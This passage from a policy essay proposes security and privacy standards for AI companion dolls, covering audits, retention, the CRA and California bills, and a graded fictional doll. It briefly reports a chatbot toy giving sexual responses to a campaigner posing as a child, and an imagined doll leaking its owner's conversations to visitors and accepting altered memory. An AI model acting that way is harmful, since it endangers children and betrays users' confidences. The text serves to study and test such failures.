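The voice test would check that the server refuses every action that speech must not trigger. Testing whether the device withholds secrets from visitors takes many trials, because this depends partly on recognising who is speaking. If a device passes n independent trials without a failure, an auditor can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing a rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the result applies only to the kinds of voices and rooms tested.

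An independent audit would cover the server, staff console and suppliers as well as the doll, and the auditor would repeat it after major changes. The maker would publish a summary with the software version, the date and any failed tests.

The CRA's five-year support period is a good minimum for an expensive doll. The standard could also require manufacturers to disconnect app versions with serious flaws, while keeping the physical controls working without the server.

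To prepare for insolvency, the standard could require makers to write Saubestre's opt-in proposal into their privacy policies before selling any dolls, and to set aside money for a final data export and deletion. No product standard can override bankruptcy law, so this requirement is less certain to work than the others.

### Objections to regulation

#### Small makers cannot afford it

An audit costs roughly the same however many dolls a company sells. If it cost €50,000, it would add €100 to the price of each doll for a maker that sold 500, and €1 for a maker that sold 50,000. The CRA's largest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover up to €600 million, which could in theory exceed a small maker's annual sales. The Act requires regulators to consider a company's size, and it exempts small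 firms from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline.

Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a small team can hold the secrets of hundreds of thousands of people. Duties could instead grow with the amount of data a company keeps. A company that stores no conversations on its servers could skip most of the server audit, which would help small companies and give every company a reason to store less.

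The California ban offers no such incentive, except that it may not cover toys without a memory. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) calls the ban too broad and argues that it would deny children technology that could benefit them and discourage innovation. A California State Assembly analysis lists the state's retailers' association among the opponents and the American Academy of Pediatrics in California among the supporters.

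The objection has some force, since the ban treats careful and careless makers alike. Supporters reply that the pause gives the state time to write proper standards, and the record of Bondu and Miko makes caution reasonable. But SB 867 does not require anyone to write those standards, so the ban could expire in 2031 without them.

#### Safety laws require companies to keep logs

California's SB 243 would not support an operator's claim that it needs full conversations to comply with laws on suicide and self-harm. From July 2027, operators will have to report how often they referred users to crisis services and describe their protocols, but the reports must not include users' personal information. An operator could produce these reports from a count of referrals and a written procedure.

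Lawsuits are a stronger reason to keep text. SB 243 lets injured people sue, and both a grieving family and the company may need the conversation as evidence. Flagged extracts would meet much of this need, and a company that expects a particular lawsuit has to preserve the relevant chats anyway. Deleting the rest would lose some evidence of harm that develops slowly, but storing every user's confidences for years seems the greater risk.

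#### Overseas sellers can ignore the rules

*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. One of them, a plush bunny marketed for toddlers, could clone a parent's voice and gave sexual responses when an adult campaigner posed as a young child. Amazon began removing the bunny after a newspaper asked about it, and the government opened an investigation.

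Penalties may also be impossible to collect. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of robot toys, over an app that let another company collect children's locations without parental consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor could not pay.

Regulators have more influence over the companies that bring these products to buyers than over the makers. UK and EU rules already place duties on importers and distributors, and a marketplace or app store can remove a product within hours. A standard would help if stores demanded proof of compliance before listing a companion product, though direct sales from overseas websites would remain hard to stop. Weak enforcement is a good reason to focus on stores, but honest makers still need clear rules.

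#### Certificates prove little

A certificate can cover a doll's radio but not the server that stores its conversations. It also describes one version of the product on one date, while a companion maker may update its model every few weeks. Many makers will declare their own conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). When an outside body examines a product, it needs the manufacturer's agreement to release its evaluation report, so buyers may never learn what it tested.

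These are good reasons to distrust a certification logo with no details, but a certificate is more useful if buyers can read its scope, tests, failures and expiry date. Even a thorough audit can miss a flaw, so a certificate should not limit a maker's duty to investigate flaws reported later.

### Grading an invented doll

Marlowe is an imaginary adult doll that its maker sells in the EU, Britain and the United States from March 2027. Every account has a unique password, and the maker promises five years of updates. An auditor grades a control as met only after seeing it work.

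| Control | What the auditor finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and access checks | Two test accounts cannot read each other's chats, but the staff console is open to the internet | Partly met |
| Retention limit | The policy says "as long as necessary", and the database holds two years of chats | Not met |
| Deletion | A deleted chat disappears, but an invented fact from it survives in a summary | Partly met |
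| Separate consent to training | Accepting the terms also permits training | Not met |
| Protected memory and prompts | The server rejects an altered persona but accepts an altered memory | Partly met |
| Voice-channel limits | The server blocks forbidden actions, but the doll tells a visitor about the owner's last conversation | Not met |
| Handling of reported flaws | The company answers a test report in two days, and the tester confirms the repair | Met |
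| Support period | Updates will last five years, but an app version with a known flaw still connects | Partly met |
| Physical stop or release | A button cuts power to the motors while the server is off | Met |
| Independent audit | A laboratory tested the doll's software but not the server | Partly met |
| Deletion on insolvency | The policy lets a buyer receive every chat | Not met |

Marlowe fully meets two controls, partly meets five and fails four. It would probably satisfy all three of the UK's device rules, because it has unique passwords, a contact for security reports and a published support period. Its vague retention policy and bundled consent would probably violate the GDPR. Most of the CRA would not apply to dolls that enter the EU market before 11 December 2027.

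An average score would hide the most urgent problems. The auditor should advise against selling Marlowe until the company blocks public access to the staff console and adds a guest mode that keeps the doll from revealing its owner's secrets to visitors.

The company can fix the other three failed controls without changing the doll's hardware. It can delete messages after 30 days, remove training from the general terms and rewrite the sale clause to require new consent. It also has to stop using any model it trained on customers' chats without valid consent, and retrain from a version that was never trained on those chats.
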